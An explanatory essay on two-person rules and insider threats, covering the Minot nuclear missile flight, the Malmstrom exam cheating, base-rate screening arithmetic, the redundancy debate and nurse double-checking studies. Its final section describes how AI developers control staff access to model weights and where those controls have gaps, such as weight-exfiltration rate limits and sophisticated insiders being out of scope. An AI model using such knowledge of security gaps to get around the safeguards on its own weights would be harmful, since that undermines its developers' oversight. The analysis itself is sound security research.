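The official timeline indicates how hurried the storage check was. It lists structures opening between 8:20 and 8:49 a.m. and missiles leaving at 8:44 and 9:12. If those times refer to two shelters in order, each load left about 24 minutes after its door opened, roughly half the time the check should take.

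The paper sign was weak partly because, as the Defense Science Board found, unarmed missiles had to be visibly marked but no written directive described how. The pylon with dummies was correctly marked with paper and the armed pylon had none, but nobody took the missing paper as a warning.

Custody transfer, the formal handover of responsibility for a weapon, was probably the most serious loss. Under the old system, the breakout crew, the tow crew, the crew chief and the aircrew each had to compare serial numbers and sign. Copying down a serial number makes a person look at the missile itself, and a signature records who accepted it. The Air Force kept this system for the warheads of land-based missiles because, it said, those warheads regularly leave the base, while bomber weapons moved only within it, for exercises. That reason weakened once Minot began flying missiles to Louisiana, even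 supposedly unarmed ones.

The remaining instructions were open to interpretation. Checklists told the breakout crew and the aircrew to "verify which payload is installed", and some of the crews the Defense Science Board interviewed did not think this required a physical check. The radar navigator told investigators that his training had covered only a spot check. Some members of his squadron agreed that spot checks had become the squadron's habit, although they thought a proper spot check should include both pylons. Spencer and colleagues also found that a step requiring loaders to check each missile's status had been removed from the loading checklist during the previous ten years.

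According to Spencer and colleagues, the bomb wing at Minot recognized in the spring of 2007 that its people could mistake a nuclear warhead for a non-nuclear one. Staff at a meeting dismissed the idea because they thought there were too many safeguards for it to happen. The airmen who skipped those safeguards a few months later may have reasoned similarly, each trusting that another check would catch a mistake. Skipping them had probably also done no harm on earlier flights, when the missiles really were unarmed.

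### Why the inspectors missed it

Minot usually did well in its inspections, which were of two main kinds. A nuclear surety inspection, held at least every 18 months, tested whether a unit followed the rules for handling weapons safely. An operational readiness inspection tested whether it could carry out its wartime mission. The Air Force had stopped nuclear operational readiness inspections in the early 1990s and brought them back in 1996 in a reduced form. Some inspections required a unit to prepare only one aircraft. In the past, a unit had to prepare everything the war plan required, which made weaknesses much harder to hide.

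Units also knew when inspectors were coming, sometimes 18 months in advance. An Air Force review led by Major General Polly Peyer found that many units used the time to pick their best people and equipment for the visit. An inspector at Minot would therefore have seen a chosen crew working carefully through the checklist, rather than a tired crew hurrying to send off another load of old missiles.

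Attention to the nuclear mission had also declined higher in the Air Force. After the Cold War, the Air Force broke up Strategic Air Command, which had run its nuclear bombers and missiles, and gave the bombers to a command that mainly flew fighters. B-52 crews and weapons handlers told the Defense Science Board that they spent between 5 and 20 percent of their time on the nuclear mission. The bomber's instructor pilot on 30 August, a distinguished graduate of the Air Force's weapons school, had never touched a nuclear weapon.

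The Air Force's leaders described the flight as an isolated incident involving a small group of airmen. Senator John Warner observed that this conflicted with the Air Force's own finding of a long decline in discipline. The evidence favors the finding of a long decline. The shortcuts involved two bases, other crews were just as confused about what "verify" meant, and the signed handover was no longer used for bomber weapons in general. The mistake in the schedule was the unusual event that week, and it went uncaught because of the shortcuts.

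### Punishments and recommendations

The Air Force relieved the commander of Minot's munitions squadron almost immediately. In October 2007 it relieved three colonels, who commanded Minot's bomb wing, Minot's maintenance group, and Barksdale's operations group. The two Minot colonels had held their posts only since June, according to DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*, so most of the decline predated them.

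Air Combat Command also barred 90 people from nuclear duties. The Air Force called this temporary decertification, although it was closer to what the current PRP manual calls suspension. Raaberg agreed at the hearing that about 25 people had failed to do something their duties required. The Air Force restored others he found had not been involved. Thirteen people faced action under military law. Spencer and colleagues note that no general was disciplined over the flight itself.

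Minot's bomb wing lost its certification for nuclear operations and regained it in March 2008. When inspectors returned in May, the wing reportedly received unsatisfactory grades for security during mock attacks.

The Defense Science Board made 16 recommendations. Only four of them deal with how crews handle weapons:

- the wing commander should approve any movement of nuclear weapons or nuclear-capable cruise missiles outside the storage area;
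- crews should again check serial numbers and sign a form at each change of custody;
- nuclear weapons should not share a storage structure with anything non-nuclear;
- readiness inspections should test everything a unit would have to do in war.

Ten of the others concern who focuses on nuclear work. They include creating an assistant secretary of defense for nuclear matters and having B-52 squadrons take turns concentrating on the nuclear mission. The last two are that national leaders should keep saying that the nuclear deterrent is essential, and that the defense secretary should make sure the lessons last. Welch told the senators he thought this was necessary because his task force and others had reported problems for years, and each time the Air Force or the Pentagon had fixed them and then let its attention fade.

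The Air Force soon banned storing nuclear and conventional weapons in the same structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* (2008). By then the reviews had produced about 128 recommendations, and the Air Force had carried out 41.

### The shipment to Taiwan

In March 2008 the government acknowledged a second failure. The Air Force and the Defense Logistics Agency, which runs military warehouses, had sent Taiwan four classified parts of a nuclear missile instead of helicopter batteries. The parts were forward sections of a reentry vehicle, the casing that protects a warhead as it falls toward its target. Spencer and colleagues describe how it happened:

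1. In March 2005 an official three months into the job decided that F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming had too many forward sections, and told the base to send four of them to a warehouse at Hill Air Force Base in Utah.
2. Staff at Warren put the shipping papers inside the container but did not mark the outside properly.
3. Staff at Hill did not open the container or return a receipt, and Warren did not ask for one.
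4. When a scan of the container's barcode failed, the warehouse staff labeled it with a stock number that they had picked arbitrarily. It was the number for a helicopter battery.
5. In 2006 the warehouse shipped the container to Taiwan, which had ordered 135 such batteries.

Taiwan reported the error in January 2007. The American government took fourteen months, and repeated requests from Taiwan, to admit it.

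As at Minot, people relied on a label or a list when they could have looked at the object. The shipment also weakens the Defense Science Board's conclusion that the forces in charge of land-based missiles, unlike the bomber force, had remained "tightly focused on their mission". The signed custody forms seemed to support that conclusion, but the parts sent to Taiwan belonged to a land-based missile, and careful missile crews offer little protection against mistakes made in a warehouse.

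In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates cited both incidents when he asked for the resignations of the Air Force's civilian head, Michael Wynne, and its top general, Michael Moseley. No military service had ever had both its leaders forced out at once.

### A new command, and the charge of advocacy

Gates also asked James Schlesinger, the former defense secretary, to review how the Pentagon managed nuclear weapons. His task force's work led to Air Force Global Strike Command, which began operating in August 2009 and took over the land-based missiles and the nuclear bombers. This went further than the Defense Science Board had recommended. Welch's group had considered placing all the Air Force's nuclear forces under one of its subordinate headquarters, but feared that such a large reorganization would delay the most important fixes.

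It is hard to tell how much the new command improved safety. Generals have testified to a sharper focus, but they were describing their own work. Some of the most senior officers Spencer and colleagues interviewed doubted that the Air Force had properly analyzed the causes, because its biggest changes did not address the best-documented failures.

Hans Kristensen, who studies nuclear forces at the Federation of American Scientists, argued in *The Minot Investigations* that the reviews had moved from fixing problems to promoting nuclear weapons. He mainly criticized Schlesinger's second report. He accepted that many of its recommendations were reasonable, but objected that it also called for a successor to the Navy's nuclear Tomahawk cruise missile and defended keeping American nuclear bombs in Europe. He partly blamed Gates, who had asked the task force both to examine controls on the weapons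 and to strengthen international belief in the American deterrent. Kristensen thought the military had paid less attention to nuclear weapons because they had become less important to national security, and that the reviews should have considered whether some nuclear missions were still needed.

Welch had made the opposing argument to the senators, saying that the people who maintain nuclear weapons read the news and will not take the necessary care if they hear only that the weapons are useless. He is probably right that morale affects care. That supports telling technicians that their work matters, but it does not show that the country needs a new cruise missile. The Defense Science Board itself wrote that the case for careful handling depends only on the United States having a large stockpile and keeping one for a long time. That is true whatever the country decides about Tomahawks or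 Europe, so the reviewers could have left those questions out.

Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* recounts that the board looked again three and a half years after the flight and found that the response had made inspections excessive. Some units in Europe with fewer than 150 people faced 80 or 90 inspectors at a time. Units had no time to correct the faults that inspectors found, and pleasing the inspectors competed with being ready for the mission. The reliability program had tightened too, although unreliable people had not caused the incident. The board found that people were already being suspended automatically for getting medical care off base, a practice that still drew complaints in 2014. It recommended returning to the normal 18-month inspection cycle and dropping any reliability restrictions that went beyond the Defense Department's own.

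## What screening and a second person fail to catch

The airmen at Minot made an honest mistake. In two later cases, people at nuclear missile bases broke the rules on purpose, one group for two years and the other for months. The Air Force discovered both by chance, through messages and a video that the offenders had sent from their phones.

### Cheating at Malmstrom

Missile launch officers hold critical positions, so all of them have passed the PRP's fuller screening. About 200 of them were in charge of 150 missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. From November 2011 to November 2013, some of these officers shared answers to their proficiency exams. The exams tested how well they handled emergency war orders, the messages that direct the targeting and launching of missiles (Burns, 2014, *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring*).

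Investigators implicated 100 officers and cleared nine, according to the *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). The remaining 91 made up nearly half the base's launch officers. Some had cheated once, some had cheated many times, and others had only known about it. Four junior officers, whom investigators called "the librarians", were at the center of the cheating and sent answers by text message. One text included a photograph of a classified answer.

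Air Force investigators discovered the cheating by accident when they found test material on officers' phones, which they were examining in a drug case that involved several bases. Their final report acknowledged that the cheating might otherwise have stayed hidden, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership*.

Despite the PRP's duty to report, nobody at Malmstrom reported the cheating for two years. According to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*, five officers knew of it and said nothing. Deborah Lee James, the Air Force's civilian head, said that one person speaking up could have changed the outcome.

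Most of the officers who cheated probably knew the material. After the scandal, 472 missile officers from across the force retook the exam and 95.6 percent passed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions, and officers felt they needed 100. Investigators concluded that commanders had demanded perfect scores while tacitly condoning rule-bending, the Observer-Reporter reported. The PRP looks for problems in individuals, such as debt or heavy drinking, so it is poorly suited to finding a temptation that a unit's leaders have created for everyone in it.

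The same pressure led to cheating at a Navy nuclear propulsion school in Charleston, which Welch and Harvey's 2014 review for the Department of Defense also covered. Sailors there had to pass an exam to qualify for a post they needed in order to become chief petty officers.

The cheating may have spread to the Air Force's other two missile bases, though its leaders suggested it had not. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the nuclear forces, told reporters that investigators had questioned focus groups at those bases, that he had asked every crew member to disclose anything they knew about cheating, and that nobody elsewhere had reported any. Investigators did not search phones at the other bases because they had no evidence pointing to cheating there. But the officers at Malmstrom had had the same duty to disclose for two years and had said nothing, so silence at the other bases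 is weak evidence of innocence.

The Air Force removed nine commanders at Malmstrom, and the head of the missile wing resigned. A year later, 16 of the officers had received nonjudicial punishment, including loss of pay, and most of the rest milder administrative action, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015).

### The drug ring at F.E. Warren

A group of airmen at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, whose missile wing operates a third of the country's land-based nuclear missiles, bought, distributed and used LSD and other illegal drugs. The Associated Press reported the case from court records it obtained (Los Angeles Times, 2018). One airman testified that he first took LSD in the summer of 2015. The ring lasted until March 2016, when a member posted a Snapchat video of himself smoking marijuana, which led Air Force investigators to the group. The Air Force disciplined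 14 airmen, and courts-martial convicted six of them of using or distributing LSD, or both.

The ring's leader had anticipated this danger. In a video of a gathering in late 2015, he announced rules for taking LSD, starting with "No social media at all."

The Associated Press describes the airmen as entrusted with guarding missiles but does not say which of them were certified for nuclear duty. None was accused of using drugs at work. An Air Force spokesman said several checks ensure that airmen are sober when they report for duty. But the records do not show how long before a shift any of them had taken LSD, and one airman described hours of panic after a dose.

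The Pentagon dropped LSD from its standard drug tests in December 2006 because so few people tested positive for it. That was a reasonable way to save money, but anyone who knew the policy could then take LSD with little fear of a urine test. This gap only partly explains why testing missed the drug use, because the leader also pleaded guilty to using cocaine, ecstasy and marijuana. A drug like cocaine usually leaves the body within days, so a test can miss it unless it is given soon after use.

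### Warnings that nobody acts on

Colleagues often notice that something is wrong before an insider does harm. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by the nuclear security researchers Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, describes cases in which colleagues noticed and nobody acted. It draws on banks, casinos and bodyguards as well as nuclear sites.

The most extreme case is Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in November 2009. For years he had defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues and supervisors, yet all his formal evaluations were positive. Removing an officer took a lot of work, the Army was short of psychiatrists, and he was about to transfer to another base, where others would have to deal with him. Some officers also feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look like discrimination. The detailed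 files that might have revealed a pattern stayed at each base, and the Army destroyed them when he left. When investigators from a counterterrorism task force looked into his emails to a foreign extremist, they read only the positive evaluations and closed the matter.

Workers at nuclear sites can fail to report warning signs. Between 2002 and 2008 Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants, where he had unescorted access to non-vital areas. He called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report such remarks, but apparently none of the union members did. Yemen arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

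A duty to report does not remove the reasons Hasan's colleagues had to keep quiet. Someone who reports a colleague loses time and friendships, and in nearly every case the colleague would have done no harm anyway. Bunn and Sagan suggest that managers test how well their own staff report problems instead of assuming that the reporting rule works.

In one study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97 percent had worried supervisors or coworkers beforehand. The study looked only at saboteurs, so it doesn't show how many harmless employees cause the same worries. A manager would need to know that to judge how likely an employee who causes concern is to be a saboteur.

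### Looking for two people in ten thousand

Imagine a nuclear force of 10,000 people, two of whom would deliberately misuse a weapon if they had the chance. The screening process correctly flags 80 percent of dangerous people and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. That would be very good performance for a prediction about behavior nobody has yet shown. On average, the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
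|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.6 | 499.9 | 501.5 |
| Passed | 0.4 | 9,498.1 | 9,498.5 |
| Total | 2 | 9,998 | 10,000 |

The screen flags about 500 people, of whom one or two are dangerous, so each flagged person has about a 1 in 313 chance of being dangerous. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When a danger is very rare, even a small error rate among harmless people produces far more false alarms than true ones.

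A commander could remove all 500. The force would lose a twentieth of its people, nearly all of them wrongly, and there would still be a 36 percent chance that at least one of the two dangerous people had passed the test. Giving the 500 a second, equally accurate test with unrelated errors would cut the list to about 26. But each dangerous person would then have two chances to pass, and the probability of missing at least one would rise to 59 percent.

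The screen still helps somewhat against these two people. It reduces the proportion who are dangerous from one in 5,000 before screening to about one in 24,000 among those who pass. But the drawbacks are serious, and passing does not prove that any particular technician is safe.

The same screen is much more useful against common problems. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 people drink heavily enough to be a danger at work. The screen finds 320 of them and wrongly flags 480 others, so two in five of the people it flags have a real problem. A doctor or commander can review each case and quickly clear many of the people wrongly flagged. The PRP's average removal rate of about 4 percent a year from 1975 to 1990 is plausible for a program that looks for impairment, but it doesn't show that the program can find a saboteur.

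Screening can also change behavior. An airman who expects a urine test may decide not to take drugs, as the fall in military drug use during the 1980s suggests. Someone planning theft or espionage may not apply for a job that requires an investigation, although there is no record of how many people are deterred this way.

Malmstrom offers some support for stricter screening too. Three of the four librarians were also under investigation for drugs, and Wilson said the cheating would probably never have happened if they had not been there. Finding their alleged drug use earlier might therefore have prevented the cheating, which nobody was testing for. But Wilson was guessing about what the other officers would have done, and the pressure for perfect scores would have remained.

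### Four checks that fail together

A second person is meant to catch what screening misses. The argument for adding people is that the miss rates of independent checks multiply. If each check misses one error in ten, two checks together miss one in 100, and four miss one in 10,000.

The calculation holds only if the checks fail independently. Suppose that one time in twenty all four people share a false belief, such as that the missile in front of them is unarmed, and none of them really looks. The chance that an error gets through is then:

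1/20 + (19/20 × 1/10,000) ≈ 0.0501

About one error in twenty now gets through, roughly 500 times as many as before. Almost all of the risk comes from the shared belief, which caused the successive payload checks at Minot to fail.

The numbers are invented, but they show where extra effort would help. Adding a fifth person who can hold the same false belief would hardly change the result. Making the belief half as common would halve the failures. Adding a check that does not depend on the belief would help more. For example, a scanner could read each missile's serial number and block the move if the number is on the wrong list. Even if the scanner missed one error in ten, it would cut failures tenfold.

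The Air Force relies partly on seals as an independent check when no two-person team is present, but seals can be defeated. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of seal in common commercial and government use. Testers defeated all of them without being detected by the usual inspection, in about five minutes on average and with materials from a hardware store. Seals may still deter a careless thief, but an insider who knows how colleagues inspect them has an advantage.

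Engineers can also be wrong about whether backup systems will fail independently. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) discusses the DC-10, an airliner which had three hydraulic systems so that losing one or two would not matter. Its designers considered losing all three practically impossible. In 1989, the tail engine of one DC-10 broke apart and all three systems failed.

### Can more guards make a site less secure?

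After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could increase the danger they were supposed to reduce. Redundancy means having more people or parts than a task needs, so that one can fail without disaster. Sagan described three ways redundancy can backfire.

The first is a common-mode error, in which one fault disables everything at once. In Sagan's example, a second aircraft engine protects against the first one stopping, but each engine also adds a chance of a fire that destroys the whole plane. Suppose each engine stops on one flight in 100 and catches fire on one flight in 10,000. A plane with one engine would be lost on about 101 flights in 10,000. Two engines would reduce that to about 3, but four would raise it to 4, because the third and fourth engines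 cause more crashes than they prevent. An extra guard at a nuclear site adds a similar risk, because the guard may secretly work for the attackers.

Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to act. Bunn and Sagan later described an example. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which stores enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and nobody came. Guards inside the building heard the protesters hammering on the wall before dawn and assumed it was construction work. Fatigue with false alarms explains much of this, but each guard could also have assumed that somebody else knew what the noise was.

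The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. For example, a manager who has just doubled the number of guards might put off repairing broken cameras.

The sharpest exchange was over how strong these effects are. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) showed that Sagan's illustration of shirking depended heavily on its assumptions. Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75 percent effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so that it reaches zero with six guards. Bunn asked what would happen if each extra guard instead reduced the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion. The table shows the chance that at least one guard does the job.

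| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considered the proportional version more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't believe that six guards are useless. No public data showed which version was right. All three versions also treat the guards as independent except for the shirking, so none allows for a traitor or a false belief shared among the guards.

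Bunn added reasons why more guards might help. Guards at some American power plants had said that they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose. A larger force might stay and fight. One traitor could be disastrous among five guards facing three attackers, but would matter much less among 20. A small force may also be unable to spare two people for each critical task, so hiring more guards can make a two-person rule possible. He noted that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

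Bunn also agreed with some of Sagan's concerns and added that a site that expands its guard force in a hurry may overwork its existing guards or shorten background checks on new ones. He proposed settling the question with data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in, using equipment similar to laser tag. He recognized that these exercises have a weakness, because guards who know a test is under way are unlikely to shirk.

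Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought the argument overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy, and distinguished between failures that spread from one part to another and failures with a common outside cause. The remedies differ: separating two technicians' work might prevent one from misleading the other, but it would not help if both read the same wrong list. George Apostolakis, another critic, doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, since one guard may be unable to do the whole job alone.

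*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tests Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation in which officials who see a gap in security hire more guards. Infiltrators make this policy backfire, and shirking wastes effort and makes the infiltration worse. Overcompensation does not cause a backfire by itself but leaves the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. The simulation shows that Sagan's account is internally consistent, but not how common such failures are. Its main result also depends on the assumption that the capacity to supervise guards stays constant as their number grows, which makes infiltration easier with each round of hiring. A site that expanded its vetting along with its guard force would fare better.

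Sagan's warning applies more strongly to adding guards than to adding a partner, because each new guard may be able to open a gate alone. A second technician is also a potential insider threat, but the two-person rule limits what either technician can do alone. The warning still applies to partners in that each may relax because the other is there.

### Experiments on double-checking

Hospitals have studied this risk more openly than the military has. Many require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026), a systematic review, found that nurses follow the rule inconsistently because they are interrupted, have too much work, cannot find a second nurse or do not think the check is necessary.

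Even a completed check may add little. In an independent double-check, the second nurse works out the dose separately and then compares answers with the first. In a "primed" check, the second nurse already knows the answer and only confirms it. If the first nurse says, "This is five milligrams, isn't it?", the second is likely to see five milligrams. Both kinds of check leave the same two signatures on the chart, so the record doesn't show which one was done.

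People may skip most of a double-check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), hospital staff handled an opioid in a simulated room that contained planted errors and hazards. The typical participant spotted or avoided six of the eight, but completed only one of the seven steps of the double-check. Forty-eight percent checked the dose, and fewer than 30 percent completed any other single step. Doctors did no better than nurses. People may take more care with a real patient, or less when they are busy and nobody is watching.

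Evidence on whether double-checking prevents errors is mixed. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* (2024) linked it to a 30 percent lower risk of missed doses, with a missed dose in 11 of the 260 prescriptions that staff had double-checked. This was not a controlled experiment, so the staff who double-checked may also have been more careful in other ways. The same article cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most studies in that review had not established whether the checks were independent, so they cannot show that an independent check fails, but they do suggest that simply requiring a second signature achieves little.

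An aviation experiment isolated the effect of a partner more directly. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone, under different instructions, using automated aids that were sometimes wrong. The researchers counted omission errors, in which participants failed to respond to a problem because the automation had not pointed it out, and commission errors, in which they followed an automated instruction that other information contradicted.

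The crews did no better than the people working alone on either measure. Training about these errors reduced errors of commission but not of omission. In related experiments, the problem persisted among professional pilots as well as students.

These results fit the arithmetic of shared beliefs, since two people who rely on the same display can both be wrong when it is wrong, and a missing alarm gives neither of them a reason to look. Omissions may be harder to train away because nothing prompts the trained response. A weapons crew has a similar problem if both members trust the same work list. Nobody in the experiment was trying to deceive a colleague, so it did not test whether a partner helps against sabotage. A technician can also watch another connect a cable, which provides different information from the screen that a pilot and copilot share.

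The research supports giving the second person a separate source of information and a separate task. For example, one technician could read a serial number from the weapon while the other, who has not seen it, reads the number from the official record, and only then would they compare the two. Showing the second person both numbers and asking them to agree is a much weaker check.

### Collusion and coercion

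Two people can also fail as a safeguard because they are working together. In the imaginary force of 10,000 with two dangerous members, the chance that a random pair consists of exactly those two is about one in 50 million. That figure understates the risk of a conspiracy, because one conspirator can recruit the other or arrange to share a shift.

The cheating at Malmstrom shows how quickly the odds of pairing two officers involved in misconduct can rise. If the base had paired its 200 launch officers at random, about one pair in five would have consisted of two officers implicated in the scandal. Helping a friend cheat on an exam is far less serious than sabotaging a missile, and nothing suggests that any of these officers would have sabotaged one. But the scandal does show that a large group of certified people can keep a secret from their commanders for two years.

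Bunn and Sagan cite a database of insider crimes in which about 10 percent were conspiracies. The share might be higher at sites with a two-person rule, because the rule blocks many of the crimes that one person could commit alone. In 1998, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which could have been enough for a bomb. Yet in a later survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

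Guards can be conspirators too. In 1984, after the Indian army attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi received death threats and officials strengthened her guard. Some proposed moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused, saying she could not claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her house. On 31 October two of her Sikh guards, one a longtime favorite and the other newly added, killed her. The officer in charge later said the new arrangements were designed to stop an attack from outside. The proposed transfer might have saved her, but it would have treated every Sikh guard as a suspect when nearly all were presumably loyal.

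Coercion can defeat the rule even if both people are loyal. On 26 November 1983, six armed men entered a Brink's-Mat warehouse near London's Heathrow Airport. According to Pedersen, two guards held the keys to the vault and each knew part of its combination, an example of split knowledge. The robbers poured a flammable liquid over both guards and threatened them until they cooperated. They left with three tons of gold and two boxes of diamonds.

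An employee who pretended to be a victim had helped the robbers. He had given them a key to the front door, details of the alarm, and the identities of the two guards. Dividing the combination prevented him from opening the vault himself, but the control failed because he could tell the robbers exactly whom to threaten. When a secret is split, the names of the people who hold the parts also need protection.

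It can be hard to tell afterwards whether someone was a victim or a conspirator. In the Northern Bank robbery of 2004, a gang seized the families of two officials. Prosecutors later charged one of the officials with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

Assigning partners at short notice makes it harder for a conspirator to arrange a shift with an accomplice. Adding a third person means a gang must recruit or threaten more people. Coercion is easier to resist if someone beyond the gang's reach must also act, which is one advantage of the remote alarm posts that monitor the Air Force's component vaults. None of these measures is certain to work.

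### The cockpit after Germanwings

Airlines have had to decide whether requiring a second person in the cockpit is worthwhile. On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The copilot locked the door, which airlines had reinforced to keep out hijackers, and the captain could not get back in. The copilot flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Doctors had declared him unfit to work, but he had hidden this from his employer.

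Within days the European Union's aviation safety agency recommended that at least two crew members be in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot left, a flight attendant would usually step in. In 2016 the agency relaxed this advice and let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the practice in 2017.

Critics of the rule argued that each exchange kept the cockpit door open longer and gave more people access to the controls, which could help a hijacker or a dangerous member of the cabin crew. Supporters could reply that a lone pilot can already crash the plane, while a second person can at least open the door for the captain. Airline pilot suicide is so rare that crash statistics are unlikely to show whether the rule makes flying safer. The flight attendant is also a limited safeguard, because someone without pilot training may not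 recognize a dangerous autopilot setting until the plane has begun to descend.

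## How AI developers now control staff access to unreleased models

At least two AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, apply a version of the two-person rule to their models' weights by requiring more than one person to approve an employee's access. An employee could also misuse an unreleased model without copying its weights, either by using it for something the company forbids, perhaps with its safeguards switched off, or by changing how the company trains or monitors it. Developers have published much less about how they would prevent these kinds of misuse.

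Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has described both its controls and several cases in which they failed. Its weaknesses are therefore easier to see than its competitors', but they are not necessarily worse.

### Copying the weights

Anthropic explained its form of multi-party authorization in May 2025, when Anthropic reported on a set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. An employee who needs access to the weights must:

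1. log in with a physical security key;
2. give a reason for the request;
3. get a second person's approval at the time of the request.

The permission lasts for a limited period and then expires automatically.

Anthropic says it aims to make an attacker who takes over one employee's account less likely to reach the weights. An approver can help by asking that employee whether the request is real, but is less useful against a dishonest employee, who can supply a plausible reason. In a no-lone zone, the second person stays and watches the work. Anthropic describes no such duty for its approvers, and after approval it relies on logs, automated alarms and limits on the network.

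One of those limits caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A frontier model's weights take up several terabytes, so a slow connection gives the security team time to notice a theft. A thief could copy two terabytes in about four and a half hours at 125 megabytes a second, but would need 23 days at one megabyte a second. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time.

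Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten security controls. Besides the approval rule and the speed limit, they include hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts and a ban on unapproved software on staff devices. The August report also lists ten, according to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them without saying which, so outsiders cannot tell whether the approval rule has exceptions.

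Anthropic does not claim that these controls would stop its most trusted staff. It puts "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of ASL-3, and defines them by access rather than skill, as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. The term therefore covers anyone entitled to ask for a colleague's approval, although the approval rule may still stop some of these people.

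Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its update log. It widened the exclusion in the same month that it announced the ASL-3 protections. In February 2026, it acknowledged that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported on 31 August that the company had reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain model weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before going back. Anthropic did not say how many accounts had standing access before or after the reduction, which would be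 the simplest measure of progress.

A stronger measure would be to keep the weights on a network with no outside connection. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that this was feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its researchers, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Little of this work had addressed the physical security that such a network would also need.

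OpenAI described a similar approval system in June 2024 in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. Access to storage that holds model weights requires approval from more than one person and expires after a set time. Like Anthropic, OpenAI did not publish how many people have access or how often approvers refuse requests. The refusal rate would help to show whether approvers check requests, although an approver who has never refused one may still be checking carefully.

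### RAND's security levels

Developers often compare their protections with a five-level security scale from RAND, where Iklé had studied unauthorized nuclear detonations. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines each level by the strongest attacker it should stop. It also identifies 38 ways to attack a developer's weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
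| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, defines five security levels for AI developers. The third, SL3, is the first meant to protect against insiders. The report recommends that developers keep model weights on a small number of monitored systems, authorize fewer people to access them, and set up an insider-threat program.

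Google DeepMind uses the scale in its Frontier Safety Framework. The September 2025 version recommends protections around SL2 for a model that could significantly help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and around SL4 for one that could automate AI research. The framework does not specify who approves an employee's access.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, also recommends that the industry as a whole adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can automate AI research. Anthropic thinks models could do this as soon as early 2027. It says it cannot commit to meeting the recommendations alone, because a developer that stopped to meet them could fall behind less careful competitors. It plans to maintain ASL-3 or better and to research stronger security.

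### Using an unreleased model

A person inside the company can use a model without copying it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2 and said it had no current plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model available to selected customers, and had not gone through all the tests that precede a release.

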